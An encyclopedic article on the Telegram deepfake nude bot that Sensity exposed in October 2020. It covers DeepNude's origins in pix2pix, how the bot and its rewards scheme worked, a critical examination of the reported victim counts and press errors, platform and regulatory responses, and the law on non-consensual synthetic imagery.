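# The Telegram deepfake nude bot exposed by Sensity in October 2020

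## DeepNude and the software behind the bot, to July 2019

In October 2020 the Amsterdam security firm Sensity published a report on a service inside the messaging app Telegram that turned ordinary photos of clothed women into fake nudes. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli found in *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) that users had publicly shared more than 100,000 of these images by the end of July 2020. The service drew attention because it was free, it worked on a phone, and most of the women in the photos appeared to be private individuals, a few apparently under age.

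A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on many examples) so that it appears to show or record a real person. A nudify tool is software or a service that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude; the person in the photo is the target. These fakes are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that campaigners prefer terms like this to "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" wrongly implies that the person agreed.

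A Telegram bot is a small program that people operate by sending it messages in the Telegram app. The heavy computing happens on servers that the bot's operator controls, so a phone was enough to use the bot. Telegram's developer guide, *Bots*, describes bots as running entirely within the app, which is how it looks to the user. A Telegram channel is a feed of posts that people can subscribe to.

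### Face-swap videos and the 2019 count

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who opened a forum on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos altered to show the faces of famous women. Reddit closed the forum three months later, and the practice moved elsewhere. Sensity, then called Deeptrace, tried to measure it in the summer of 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and classed 96% of them as pornographic. On the five largest websites devoted to deepfake pornography, every person shown was a woman, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers.

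This count is the usual baseline for saying that the Telegram bot was something new, but it covered only videos on public websites, so it would have missed the output of a tool that produces still photos. The 99% figure for entertainers is also probably too high. The researchers took names from the videos' pages and titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people well but seldom has entries for private women. The method was therefore likely to miss the people who became the bot's main targets.

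Deepfakes did tend to target celebrities, largely because of the technology of the time. A face-swap program has to learn one particular face from many angles and in many expressions, and actresses and singers, unlike most people, appear in thousands of photos and hours of footage. One online service in the 2019 report asked customers for 250 photos of the target and then took two days. People who wanted to do the work themselves generally needed some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor, a chip that trains and runs neural networks quickly.

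*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 synthetic sexual items on the message board 4chan and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Message boards and video sites attract different material, so the two percentages don't reliably show a trend. But one would expect a shift of that size once a single photo was enough to make a fake, and DeepNude was the first widely known tool that needed only one.

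### How pix2pix turns one picture into another

DeepNude's anonymous creator, who went by Alberto, told the journalist Samantha Cole that he had built the app on pix2pix, a published research method. Cole's 2019 article for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click*, first made the app widely known.

Pix2pix is a form of generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that dates from 2014 and was the most popular technique for making synthetic images and video in 2019. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an image is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that real images score closer to 1 and generated ones closer to 0, and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS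 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Nobody has to specify what makes a picture look realistic, because the discriminator's score serves as the standard, which rises as the fakes improve.

A basic GAN produces plausible pictures, but the user can't specify what they show. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) based the output on an input picture. They trained the same system on harmless tasks such as colouring black-and-white photos, turning outlines of handbags into photos of handbags, and turning street maps into aerial photographs.

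In the maps example, each training pair consists of a piece of street map and a real aerial photo of the same place. The generator receives the map and produces an image. The discriminator then receives the map together with either the real photo or the generated one, and scores the pair. It needs both pictures because with only the aerial photo it could check whether the image looked like an aerial photo, but not whether it matched the map. When Isola and colleagues tried a discriminator that saw only the output image on street scenes, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the input.

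The training objective has two parts:

```
A(G, D) = E[ log D(x, y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x, G(x, z))) ]

P(G)    = E[ |y − G(x, z)| ]

G*      = arg min_G max_D  A(G, D) + λ · P(G)
```

Here x is the map, y is the real aerial photo of the same place and z is random noise. G is the generator, so G(x, z) is the generated photo. D is the discriminator, and D(x, y) is its score for a map and photo together. E means the average over the training examples. A is the adversarial part. P is the pixel part, the absolute difference between the real and generated photos, summed over all pixels. The number λ sets how much the pixel part counts; Isola and colleagues used 100. The last line defines the finished generator, G*, as the one that makes the total as small as possible while the discriminator is trained to make it as large as possible.

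Suppose the discriminator gives a real pair 0.9 and a fake pair 0.1. Both logarithms are then about −0.105 and A is about −0.21, close to its maximum of zero, so the discriminator is distinguishing the pairs well. If the generator improves until the fake pair scores 0.6, the second term falls to about −0.92 and A to about −1.02. The next adjustment of the discriminator will raise A again.

The pixel part keeps the generated photo close to the real one in its broad layout, but alone it produces blur. For example, a map may show a park as a plain green shape that doesn't show where the trees stand. If only the pixel difference counts, the safest guess is an even smear of green. No real aerial photo looks like that, so the discriminator scores it low, and training moves the generator towards distinct trees and shadows in places where there may be none. Isola and colleagues wrote that the networks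 produce sharp images by "hallucinating spatial structure even where it does not exist" in the input.

They also measured how convincing the results were. About 50 people saw pairs of aerial photos, one real and one generated, for a second each, and then picked the one they thought was fake. Photos from a generator trained on the pixel part alone fooled them in 0.8% of trials. Adding the adversarial part, which rewards plausibility, raised the figure to 18.9%.

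### An invented body, from one photo

Clothing in a photo is like the plain green shape on the map. The photo contains no pixels of the body beneath, so no software can recover them. A nudify tool fills the gap with something that resembles its training pictures, so the result reveals nothing about the real person's body. When Motherboard's reporters ran DeepNude on a photo of a man, the program replaced his trousers with a vulva. Alberto had trained it only on pictures of women because, he said, those were easier to find.

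Faking the body does little to lessen the harm, because the face is real and people who know the target may believe the rest. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Motherboard that to one deepfake victim "it felt like thousands saw her naked". Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of such abuse, pointed out that most American state laws on "revenge porn" did not cover deepfakes, because the nudity shown was not the victim's own.

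The other consequence is that a trained nudify tool works on new targets without further training. A face-swap program has to learn the target's face, whereas a nudify tool leaves the face as it is and has already learned, from pictures of other people, what to put in place of clothes. Patrini, Sensity's chief executive, later gave this as the reason so many of the bot's targets were private women. He told BuzzFeed News, in remarks that the Miami Herald repeated, that "only one profile picture from Facebook is enough".

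Alberto defended DeepNude by saying that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials. The program saved a practised editor only minutes per photo, since it took about 30 seconds and Motherboard put the manual job at several minutes. But most people are not practised editors, and even those who are would tire of the work after a few dozen photos. The comparison with Photoshop fails in this respect, because a program that needs no skill and can repeat the job indefinitely changes how many people will do it and how often.

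### DeepNude in June and July 2019

Alberto told Cole that he got the idea when he learned that GANs could turn a daytime photo into a night-time one, which is one of the tasks in the pix2pix paper. He mentioned fun, curiosity and the X-ray glasses in old magazine advertisements, as well as money, after earlier start-ups had failed.

DeepNude's website opened on 23 June 2019, offering a demonstration and downloads for Windows and Linux. The free version covered part of each image with a large watermark. The paid version cost $50 and reduced the watermark to a small stamp reading "FAKE", which Motherboard noted would be very easy to crop out.

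Cole's article appeared on Wednesday 26 June. Readers rushed to the site and its server crashed. On the afternoon of Thursday 27 June, DeepNude's Twitter account announced the end of the app, as Cole reported in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (2019). Sensity's 2020 report dates the website's closure to 28 June, but Cole's article, published on the day of the announcement, is the better source for when the creator gave up.

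He said in his statement that he had expected a few sales a month and had not foreseen the traffic. He added, "The probability that people will misuse it is too high." He promised refunds, ruled out further versions and asked owners not to share the program, though it would still work for anyone who had it, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. He also predicted that copies would circulate, and said "we don't want to be the ones to sell it".

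The creators offered DeepNude on an online marketplace for businesses, and on 19 July, three weeks after the statement of 27 June, an anonymous buyer bought the licence for $30,000. The sale is hard to reconcile with that statement. The sellers' listing is also the source of the figures usually quoted for DeepNude's popularity. The 2020 report gives over 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads. The 2019 report, which cites the listing in its appendix, more exactly gives 545,162 visits and 95,464 "active users" in June. One person can make several visits, and an active user is not the same as a download. The sellers also had an incentive to make the business look popular. The figures are good evidence of a large surge, but they don't reliably establish its exact size.

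Most of that surge probably came within a day of Cole's article, and some readers blamed her for it. The software engineer Kelly Ellis argued that few people would have heard of the app without Cole's coverage. Dan Bateyko and Muira McCammon discussed this criticism in Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019). The traffic partly supports Ellis's argument. But the article also led to the app's withdrawal within a day, and the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat platform Discord then moved to ban copies. No one knows how long the app, which was openly on sale, would have stayed obscure without the article.

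The bans came too late to contain the software. Programmers had reverse-engineered the downloaded app and written their own versions. GitHub removed several of these, but a spokesperson told Joseph Cox of Motherboard that the company acts on reports of abuse and does not monitor what users upload. Readers were discussing the removals on 9 July under Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019). Other copies stayed in circulation, and two new websites began selling what they advertised as an improved DeepNude, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 for a month of unlimited use.

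The buyer of 19 July paid for a licence to software that other people already had for free. The Telegram bot had opened on 11 July, and Sensity's researchers thought it probably ran on one of the free copies.

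## How the bot worked and what Sensity counted, July 2019 to July 2020

A user sent the bot a photo of a woman in a Telegram chat. The bot replied a few minutes later with a fake nude, which the user could save or forward to other people on Telegram. The bot did not work on photos of men. DeepNude had the same limitation, which is one reason to connect the two.

Ajder and colleagues called it "likely" that an open-source version of DeepNude supplied the bot's core, but they published no comparison of code or output. The program ran on the operator's servers, where outsiders could not inspect it. The timing fits, since the bot opened two weeks after DeepNude's withdrawal, but somebody could also have built a similar tool from the published pix2pix method. Ker (2020) also hedged, writing "probably" in *A deepfake bot on Telegram has been used to “strip naked” photos*. The Verge's *Deepfake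 bots on Telegram make the work of creating fake nudes dangerously* (2020) names DeepNude as the software without qualification. Ajder and colleagues were also less cautious in a post summarising their report, where they described the bot as "an evolution" of DeepNude.

Whatever code the bot used, its operator handled the difficult part of running it. Patrini told The Verge that versions of the image-processing software were free online, but that getting them to work took powerful hardware and a programmer with some understanding of computer vision. Users of the bot only had to know how to send a picture. The bot had a smaller advantage over DeepNude, which also required no programming. It saved people a download, $50 and the need for a suitable computer, and it ran inside an app that many of them already had on their phones. Patrini said in BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea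 A Telegram Network Is Sharing Fake* that his firm had "not found something similar".

Reporters disagreed about how good the pictures were. The Verge found most of them obviously fake, with smeared or pixellated skin, though some could easily fool a viewer. Wired's *A Deepfake Porn Bot Is Being Used to Abuse Thousands of Women* (2020) called some "glitchy" but said many could pass for genuine. These are impressions, as neither outlet reported a test with viewers like the one the pix2pix researchers had run on their aerial photos.

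### Coins, likes and referrals

Free users waited in a queue and received a picture with a watermark. Users could buy "premium coins" to remove the watermark and skip the queue. Twelve coins cost 100 roubles, or about $1.50 according to Ajder and colleagues, and coins were cheaper in larger purchases. The Verge reported a different price, 100 roubles for 100 pictures without watermarks over seven days, and said that some free pictures showed only partial nudity. It referred to several bots, so it may have reported another bot's prices, or a later price list for this one.

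Users could also earn access to the paid features. MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020) describes channels where users posted their fakes for others to judge. The more likes a picture got, the more tokens its maker received. Patrini compared this to playing a game. BuzzFeed News reported that customers could earn money by referring other people to the service.

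These rewards probably led people to publish fakes they would otherwise have kept private, harming the targets. They also gave users a reason to post several pictures of the same woman if she had proved popular. Both effects bear on how to interpret the headline figure, which comes from the public channels.

The bot may have done some of the publishing itself. Wired reported that the bot sent a daily gallery of new images to a channel with almost 25,000 subscribers, where a set often drew more than 3,000 views. In the BBC's *Fake naked photos of thousands of women shared online*, however, the operator said that the person who made a picture decided whether to share it. Both accounts could be true if the galleries contained only pictures that users had agreed to share.

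### Seven channels and the adverts on VK

The bot had seven associated Telegram channels. The main one, which Sensity called the central hub channel, hosted the bot. Others were for chatting, getting technical support and sharing images.

The hub gained most of its members within about six months of the launch. The first figure after the launch on Ajder and colleagues' chart is 9,088 members, and membership passed 36,000 around the turn of the year. By the summer of 2020 the channel was adding slightly fewer than 2,000 members a month, and it had 45,615 at the end of July. Wired later mentioned a channel with more than 50,000 subscribers that promoted the bot. At its summer growth rate, the hub would have had about that many by October.

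Ajder and colleagues give the combined membership of the seven channels as 101,080 in their summary and 103,585 in the body of their report, without explaining the difference. BuzzFeed News printed both numbers in one article. Double counting matters more than this small gap, because a person who joined three channels is counted three times. The number of separate accounts must be between 45,615, the membership of the hub alone, and the combined total.

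Even an accurate count of channel members would not show how many people used the bot. Some members may only have looked at other people's pictures, and someone could use the bot without joining any channel. Wired put the number of users at "thousands" a month, far below the membership figures.

The bot also had a page on VK, the largest social network in Russia, with links to the service and screenshots showing how easy it was to use. Several VK accounts posted adverts for it. VK later said that nobody had promoted such links with its paid advertising tools. In January 2020 members of the hub answered a poll about how they had found the bot. Ajder and colleagues concluded from the answers that VK had played a significant role and that promotion through other Telegram channels had also helped.

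Sensity also found more than 380 VK pages devoted to explicit deepfakes. Many of them claimed to offer bots of their own, but BuzzFeed News caused some confusion by mentioning the number in the same sentence as the Telegram bot's advertising, as if all the pages promoted that one service. Most of the competing bots had identical interfaces and payment schemes. The resemblance suggests that one product was circulating under several names, or that a few operators ran many pages, but the researchers did not establish either. Most of these bots also gave no free access, so the Telegram bot's free version seems to have set it apart.

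### What the polls can support

Much of the evidence about the users comes from polls in the hub, and nobody checked the answers. More than 7,200 people answered one about where they were from, and about 70% chose Russia or another former Soviet country, although Telegram was officially banned in Russia until 2020. Another 6% chose Spain or Latin America, and 3% chose the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or other English-speaking countries. The Miami Herald's *Fake nude photos of thousands of real women are circulating online* adds that 8% answered "nowhere".

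A different poll asked whom people wanted to undress. The most popular answer, at 63%, was "familiar girls, whom I know in real life". Ajder and colleagues reported that 70% were interested in private individuals of any kind. Only 16% chose celebrities. The seven-point difference probably reflects interest in women whom users had found on Instagram, since MIT Technology Review mentions them alongside women the users knew.

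Whoever ran the channel most likely wrote this poll. BuzzFeed News reported that Sensity had conducted it, and Rappler's *Bot network on Telegram creates deepfake nudes from social media images* (2020) said the firm had done so "surreptitiously", but both appear to be mistaken. The poll appeared in the hub on 23 July 2019, twelve days after the bot's launch and about fifteen months before Sensity's report. Ajder and colleagues wrote that it was still open when they investigated, and nowhere claimed it as their own. The BBC mistakenly placed the survey of users' locations on VK instead of Telegram.

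The respondents chose to take part, so they may differ from the bot's other users in ways we can't determine. The poll also measured what respondents were interested in, which isn't necessarily what they did. Ajder and colleagues' summary says that 70% of *targets* were private individuals, but the poll counted users. If the 16% who preferred celebrities made ten pictures each and everyone else made one, celebrities would account for about two thirds of the pictures, and the poll result would be the same.

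The researchers also looked at the images in the sharing channels. They found that most of the original photos seemed to come from social media pages or private messages, and that most of the women were private individuals, though many were influencers, video-game streamers or well-known entertainers. This broadly supports the poll, but the researchers published neither percentages nor the number of images they examined. According to MIT Technology Review, they could identify only a handful of the women, so "private" probably often meant that nobody on the team recognised the woman's face. They tried to contact the women they had identified, but none replied.

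The targets whose countries Sensity could identify came from Argentina, Italy, Russia and the United States, among others. The bot's users, most of whom spoke Russian, were therefore also choosing women from well outside Russian-speaking countries.

### Minors and extortion

Ajder and colleagues wrote that a "limited number" of the images appeared to show underage girls, but gave no figure. They could judge age only by appearance, though Patrini told MIT Technology Review that in some cases it was "quite obvious". In Britain, for example, making, distributing or possessing such an image of a child was already a crime even if the nudity was fake, as The Conversation's *Can the law stop internet bots from undressing you* explains.

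Ajder and colleagues also suggested that some users were "primarily" using the bot to make and share this material. The images alone don't establish that, because it depends on what else those users were making, and the report contains no figures for individual users.

The evidence on extortion is weaker. A diagram in the report shows how a hypothetical attack could go. Someone takes a photo from a social media page, has the bot alter it, and threatens to publish the result unless the woman pays within a day. The attacker might instead send it to her relatives and friends. Ajder and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far anyone was using the bot's images in this way outside Telegram. Patrini told The Verge that his researchers had seen no direct evidence of extortion, but that the company believed it was happening. BuzzFeed News instead reported that the team feared it was "fast approaching".

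Sensity's researchers could have missed blackmail even if it was common, because they were watching channels where users showed off their pictures to each other, and a blackmailer would normally write to the victim in private. But nothing they published shows that blackmail was common, or that it had happened at all with images from this bot.

### How many women?

The report's best-known claim is that the bot's users had targeted "approximately 104,852 women" by the end of July 2020. The number is so exact because it is a count of the fake nudes in the two most active channels, which Ajder and colleagues used as an estimate of the number of women.

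If the average woman appeared in two images, the true number for those channels would be about 52,400, and reposts would lower it further. So 104,852 is close to a maximum for the women whose fakes appeared there. It leaves out everyone whose fakes stayed in private chats or appeared only elsewhere, so Sensity thought the real total was probably much higher. That may well be right, but Sensity had no estimate of how many pictures users kept to themselves or how often the same woman appeared, so the figure is not a firm minimum for the total either.

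The claim about growth is harder to reconcile with the published data. The summary gives an increase of 198% in the last three months. The only monthly figures in the report are for one of the two channels, "image collections", which opened in October 2019:

| Month | Figure on Sensity's chart | Increase on the month before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019 | 993 | |
| November 2019 | 2,227 | 1,234 |
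| December 2019 | 3,004 | 777 |
| January 2020 | 4,940 | 1,936 |
| February 2020 | 6,235 | 1,295 |
| March 2020 | 9,186 | 2,951 |
| April 2020 | 14,942 | 5,756 |
| May 2020 | 18,561 | 3,619 |
| June 2020 | 21,269 | 2,708 |
| July 2020 | 24,168 | 2,899 |

The right-hand column is simple subtraction and does not appear in Sensity's report. Nor do the other calculations that follow.

The chart's title refers to images "uploaded", which suggests that each figure covers a single month. The ten figures would then add up to 105,525. That is 673 more than 104,852, the headline total for this channel and the other one combined, so the chart probably shows running totals, as the chart of hub members does. It is still a little worrying that the two numbers are so close. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have got the headline total by adding up a version of this chart, which would count many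 of the images several times if the entries are running totals. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

If the figures are running totals, they grew by 62% between April and July. If they are monthly uploads, the accumulated total grew by 154%. Neither matches the 198% figure, which may refer to both channels together. In that case, the two channels held about 35,200 images at the end of April, and the one without a chart must have roughly quadrupled in three months, from about 20,200 images to 80,700. That is possible, but there are no separate figures for that channel to confirm it.

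The running totals also show that new images in the charted channel peaked in April 2020, at 5,756, and slowed to about half that rate in June and July. That was still faster than in the winter, but it isn't the accelerating growth that "198% in the last 3 months" suggests.

### The 680,000 figure and the press

A much larger number appeared soon after the report. According to Rappler, Sensity found a new website advertising the bot and issued an update saying that the number of targets might be "more than 680,000". The Spanish-language Notife's *Deepfakes* traces this figure to the website's own statistics. CNET also reported the website's claim, which InsideHook's summary of that article gives as over 100,000 people having used the bot to create 700,000 *images*. It seems that the operator was counting images and that other people reported the total as a number of women, as they had with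 the 104,852.

The operator was also advertising a service, and had the same reason to exaggerate as the people who put DeepNude up for sale. The website's total works out at about seven pictures per user, which is not absurd, but nobody outside the operation is known to have checked it. If it was accurate, roughly 15% of the bot's output had reached the two public channels by July, or a little more, because the total dates from later.

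BuzzFeed News nonetheless presented the figure of 680,000 women as fact in its opening lines. International Business Times then combined the two numbers and reported 104,852 images "derived from pictures of more than 680,000 women", which would mean an average of more than six women per image.

Other outlets got dates or figures wrong. The Star's *A deepfake bot generated ‘nude’ pictures of over 100,000 women* (2020) says all 104,852 women were targeted "in July", but that figure was the total up to the end of that month. The Miami Herald reported that membership of the hub had climbed between "June 19 and July 19", apparently because its reporter read the chart's labels for June and July *2019* as days of the month. The Conversation reported the 70% from the poll as 70% of all Telegram users. The same article puts Telegram's users at more than 400 million, which would mean at least 280 million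 people were using the bot.

The Verge correctly reported the main figure as more than 100,000 images and made no claim about the number of women. Gizmodo Australia's *A Telegram Bot Has Made Thousands of Deepfake Nudes of Women* also counted images and correctly placed the polls in the bot's own channels. But New Zealand's Classification Office later repeated the less careful version as fact, writing that the bot had created simulated nudes of over 680,000 women, and in the next paragraph gave the BBC's figure of 104,852 victims.

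## Publication and the attempts to shut the bot down, October 2020 onwards

Sensity published its report on 20 October 2020. By then it had shared its sensitive data with Telegram, VK and law enforcement agencies, but neither Telegram nor VK had replied. Ajder and colleagues omitted anything that might identify the bot or the women from the public version. MIT Technology Review reported that the agencies included the FBI. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, summarising an article in La Stampa, added the Dutch police. Blitz Quotidiano also credited two young people from Crema, in northern Italy, with raising the alarm. They were presumably members of Sensity's team.

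It is less clear when Telegram first heard about the bot. The technology site Input wrote in November 2020 that Sensity had reported it at the beginning of that year, which would have given Telegram nine months or more to act before the public knew. Ajder and colleagues gave no date for their disclosure. Their data run to the end of July, so they must have sent Telegram the full findings after that, but they could have sent a warning earlier. The Input article placed the 198% growth in the month before the report, whereas Sensity's figure covered the three months to July, so its other dates may not be reliable either. An alert in early 2020 is plausible but not well established.

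Like Sensity, most of the press withheld the bot's name, and BuzzFeed News told its readers it was doing so. Motherboard had named DeepNude the year before, which brought that app a surge of visitors. Withholding the name kept the articles from advertising the bot, but MIT Technology Review reported that the bot's community was easy to find through ordinary searches.

Coverage spread quickly, and some of it was inaccurate. The next day, Singh (2020) reported in The Independent article *Naked ‘deepfake’ photos of thousands of women shared online* that Telegram had still not answered Sensity. Blitz Quotidiano reported that entertainers were the main targets and made up 16% of the images, mistaking the share of poll respondents who chose celebrities for a share of the images. Nina Jankowicz, a writer on disinformation, told BuzzFeed News that worries about fake political videos sidestepped the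 technology's main use, which was to abuse women.

### The operator's defence

The person who ran the bot, known only as "P", answered the BBC, as ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women* also notes. P called the service entertainment and said the pictures' quality was unrealistic. P also claimed to remove images of minors and block the users who had made them.

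The BBC tested the bot and got poor results, which gives some support to the point about quality. But Wired said many of the images could pass for genuine, and La Stampa, according to Blitz Quotidiano, said anyone would take them for real. The reporters may have been looking at different pictures. Users chose which images to post in the channels, and the system rewarded them for likes, so someone browsing there would probably see fewer failures than someone testing the bot on a few photos.

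If P was right about most of the pictures, their poor quality would reduce only the harm that depends on people believing the fake. Jankowicz described this harm when she said that women could lose their jobs if a convincing fake became public, especially in socially conservative countries, and that some could face violence from a partner. But a picture could be cruder than P implied and still be believed, because an employer or relative glancing at it on a phone would not examine it for smeared skin.

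Other harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the images are real. Patrini told MIT Technology Review that he had spoken with influencers and YouTubers after someone sent deepfaked sexual images of them to their sponsors, causing them great emotional and financial harm. He did not say that the images came from this bot. A sponsor may want to avoid the embarrassment even when everyone involved knows the picture is fake, and the woman still has to explain it.

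P's business also undercut the argument. The watermark was the clearest sign that one of the bot's pictures was fake, and removing it was one of the main things P sold. An operator who relied on viewers to recognise the fakes would have had no reason to offer that.

The claim about minors is hard to check from outside. Sensity found images of apparent minors in the public channels, so at best P's moderation was incomplete or slow. Removing such an image from a channel was also too late, because the bot had already made it and sent it to a user, who could have saved it. Only checking photos before the bot processed them would have prevented that, and P is not known to have done so.

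### Hidden on some devices

When MIT Technology Review published its article, Patrini said that his team had not seen "any tangible effect on these communities" since contacting the authorities. The Verge (2020) likewise found many of the channels still active.

VK was the first to respond publicly. After MIT Technology Review published its article, a VK spokesperson told the magazine that VK "doesn't tolerate such content or links" and blocks communities that distribute them, and promised an additional check. This is hard to reconcile with the more than 380 pages that Sensity had found on VK. Perhaps VK blocked such pages when someone reported them but did little to look for them itself. Sensity's report predates the promised check, so it contains no evidence of whether the check made a difference.

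Telegram made no public statement. Its press team and its founder, Pavel Durov, did not answer Wired's questions for a follow-up article, according to Input. Telegram didn't need a new law or a court order to act, because pornographic bots already broke its terms of service, as Patrini pointed out to BuzzFeed News.

By November Telegram had reportedly acted against the bot. Input wrote that people who tried to open the bot directly now got a generic message saying that the app could not display it. But the bot was still running, and people could reach it from Android phones and Telegram's Mac app. Input also reported that Apple had blocked the bot on iOS for breaking App Store rules.

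This left the bot working because Telegram hosted only the bot's account and passed messages between users and the operator's servers. Hiding the bot on iPhones only stops the iPhone app from showing the account. The account still exists, the program still runs, and the same user can continue on another device. If Telegram deletes the account instead, it stops passing on the messages, and the bot is unreachable from every device. The operator would still have the software and could try again under a new account, but would have to find the users again.

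Integrity Institute's *What do we do about Telegram?* describes the first method as Telegram's way of staying in the app stores while still hosting material that breaks their rules. Its example is channels that call for violence, but the bot seems to fit the pattern. Apple can remove Telegram from its store, but it can't switch off an individual bot, because it doesn't run Telegram's servers. So "Apple's block" was probably a restriction that Telegram applied to satisfy Apple, in which case the two blocks that Input described may have been the same.

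The bot's users and its creator had dealt with restrictions of this kind before. Ajder and colleagues found that iPhone users had already had to turn off a filter to open the bot, and that the creator had posted instructions for doing so. The creator had also advised people in countries that banned Telegram on how to get around the ban.

The operator, P, made the most visible change by wiping a public gallery of the fakes. Patrini told Wired that the groups advertising the bot had gone mostly silent, which Input attributed to the publicity. This is some evidence that exposure worked better than the reports to Telegram had, but those involved may only have been avoiding attention. Sensity was watching public channels, so it could not have distinguished users who stopped making fakes from users who moved to private chats. Wiping the gallery left copies that people had already saved or forwarded,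 and it removed material that would have helped outsiders work out how many different women were in the images Sensity counted.

### The Italian investigation

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is the only public authority known to have opened a case. It announced an investigation of Telegram on 23 October, three days after Sensity's report. The Verge's *Italian authorities are investigating deepfake bots on Telegram* quotes its reasoning that the program's ease of use made "anyone with a photo on the web" a potential victim. The Garante planned to ask Telegram for information and then judge whether the company was complying with data protection rules. Patrini wrote in an update to his summary of the report that the Garante would also consider measures against the spread of such software.

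Data protection law provided a way to act against the bot that most criminal law at the time did not. In the European Union, a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and anyone who processes it generally needs a legal ground. This applies even to an ordinary holiday photo, so the authority did not have to show that the nudity was real.

The investigation has no known outcome. In his 2021 annual address to the Italian parliament, published as *Tecnica, protezione dei dati e nuove vulnerabilità* (Stanzione, 2021), the authority's president warned that people who leave more traces of themselves online are more exposed to "deep nude" fakes. He noted in passing that the authority had opened an inquiry into Telegram on the subject, but gave no result. He also mentioned an inquiry into Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. Garante Privacy's *Press room*, a selection of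 the authority's announcements in English, lists a €20 million fine against Clearview in March 2022 but no result for the Telegram case up to February 2026. Because the list is only a selection, the authority may have closed the case without announcing it or published a decision only in Italian.

The authority issued an order to Telegram on 13 April 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in Italian data protection authority enforcement case on revenge porn* describes the case as one about the distribution of explicit material without consent. Telegram had to immediately stop the material from spreading and keep a copy as evidence. Nothing in that description connects this to the bot, though the order could easily be mistaken for the missing outcome. Stanzione had said in 2021 that the authority's approach to such cases was to require platforms to block uploads of a potential victim's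 explicit images in advance. That works for a woman who knows or fears that a particular picture exists, but most of the bot's targets probably had no idea that one did.

There is also no known arrest or prosecution of P or of anyone who used the bot, and no known date on which Telegram removed it for good. The lack of prosecutions is not very surprising, because P was anonymous, most of the women had no reason to complain to the police, and in many places it was doubtful that a fake of an adult broke any law.

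### The law in 2020

Explaining to the BBC why such services were so easy to find, Patrini said they "do not hide or operate underground, because they are not strictly outlawed". *Disturbing deepfake tool on popular messaging app Telegram is forging NUDE images* repeated his remarks.

In England and Wales, for example, the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it an offence to share a private sexual photo of someone without their consent and with the intention of causing them distress. But the Act did not cover a picture that was sexual only because somebody had altered it. Parliament had aimed the offence at people who expose private material, typically real photos of a former partner, whereas a nudify tool starts from a picture that was never private or sexual. A user could therefore openly try to humiliate a woman by posting one of the bot's fakes without committing this offence.

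Jo-Ann Pattinson and Subhajit Basu, legal researchers at the University of Leeds, explained this gap in an article for The Conversation, which the media-law blog Inforrm republished. They thought prosecutors might instead use the Communications Act 2003, which bans "grossly offensive" messages. In their reading, however, the prosecution would have to prove a hostile motive, so someone who sent the picture as a joke would probably escape conviction. The Act also covers only sending, so it would not apply to a user who made a fake and kept it.

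ASIS International reports that academics at Durham University and the University of Kent had already complained in July 2019 that, in cases involving real photos, the law was based on the perpetrator's motive rather than the victim's consent. The British government was considering fines for platforms that failed to deal with harmful material, but Pattinson and Basu thought the legislation might not pass until 2023.

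Some American states had moved faster. Virginia was one of the first to make it a crime to use deepfakes in this way. At the beginning of 2020, California was the only state that explicitly let victims sue the person who had created a pornographic deepfake of them. A criminal law depends on police and prosecutors taking up the case, while a lawsuit needs a defendant the victim can name, and Telegram users can be hard to identify. The first federal law on deepfakes, from December 2019, required annual reports on the national security risks and did not help victims.

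The law on images of minors was quite different. In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 and, for possession, the Criminal Justice Act 1988 banned indecent images of children, including fakes. Pattinson and Basu traced the principle to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which 196 countries have ratified and which obliges them to protect children from sexual exploitation. The ban is meant to protect children from being used in such material at all, not only to keep real photos private, so it applies even when the body is invented. The prosecution also does not have to show that the user wanted to cause distress.

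In Britain, the users whom P promised to block had already committed a crime. But Pattinson and Basu doubted that the law on child images made the bot itself unlawful, and they thought Telegram was not culpable under international rules as long as it removed the images people reported.

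## Nudify bots on Telegram after the report, 2021 to 2026

The design of the 2020 bot outlasted the bot. In June 2026 the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit research group, spent two weeks reviewing nudify bots on Telegram. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes much the same service as in 2020, with the same chat interface, paid credits and remote computing. Several bots gave new users free credits, and many offered more for referrals. Some had public galleries where users ranked each other's fakes. Patrini had found nothing similar to P's bot in 2020, but by 2026 such bots were a standard product with many sellers.

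### Scandals and counts, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 sexual deepfakes on Telegram caused a national outcry in South Korea. According to press reports that Jarvis summarises, the abuse affected more than 500 schools and universities and mainly targeted female students and teachers. Many of the victims and perpetrators were minors, and most of the people arrested were teenagers. That September the police opened an investigation of Telegram itself, on suspicion of abetting the spread of the images. This went further than the Italian case of 2020, which concerned data protection. Telegram reportedly cooperated only after public pressure.

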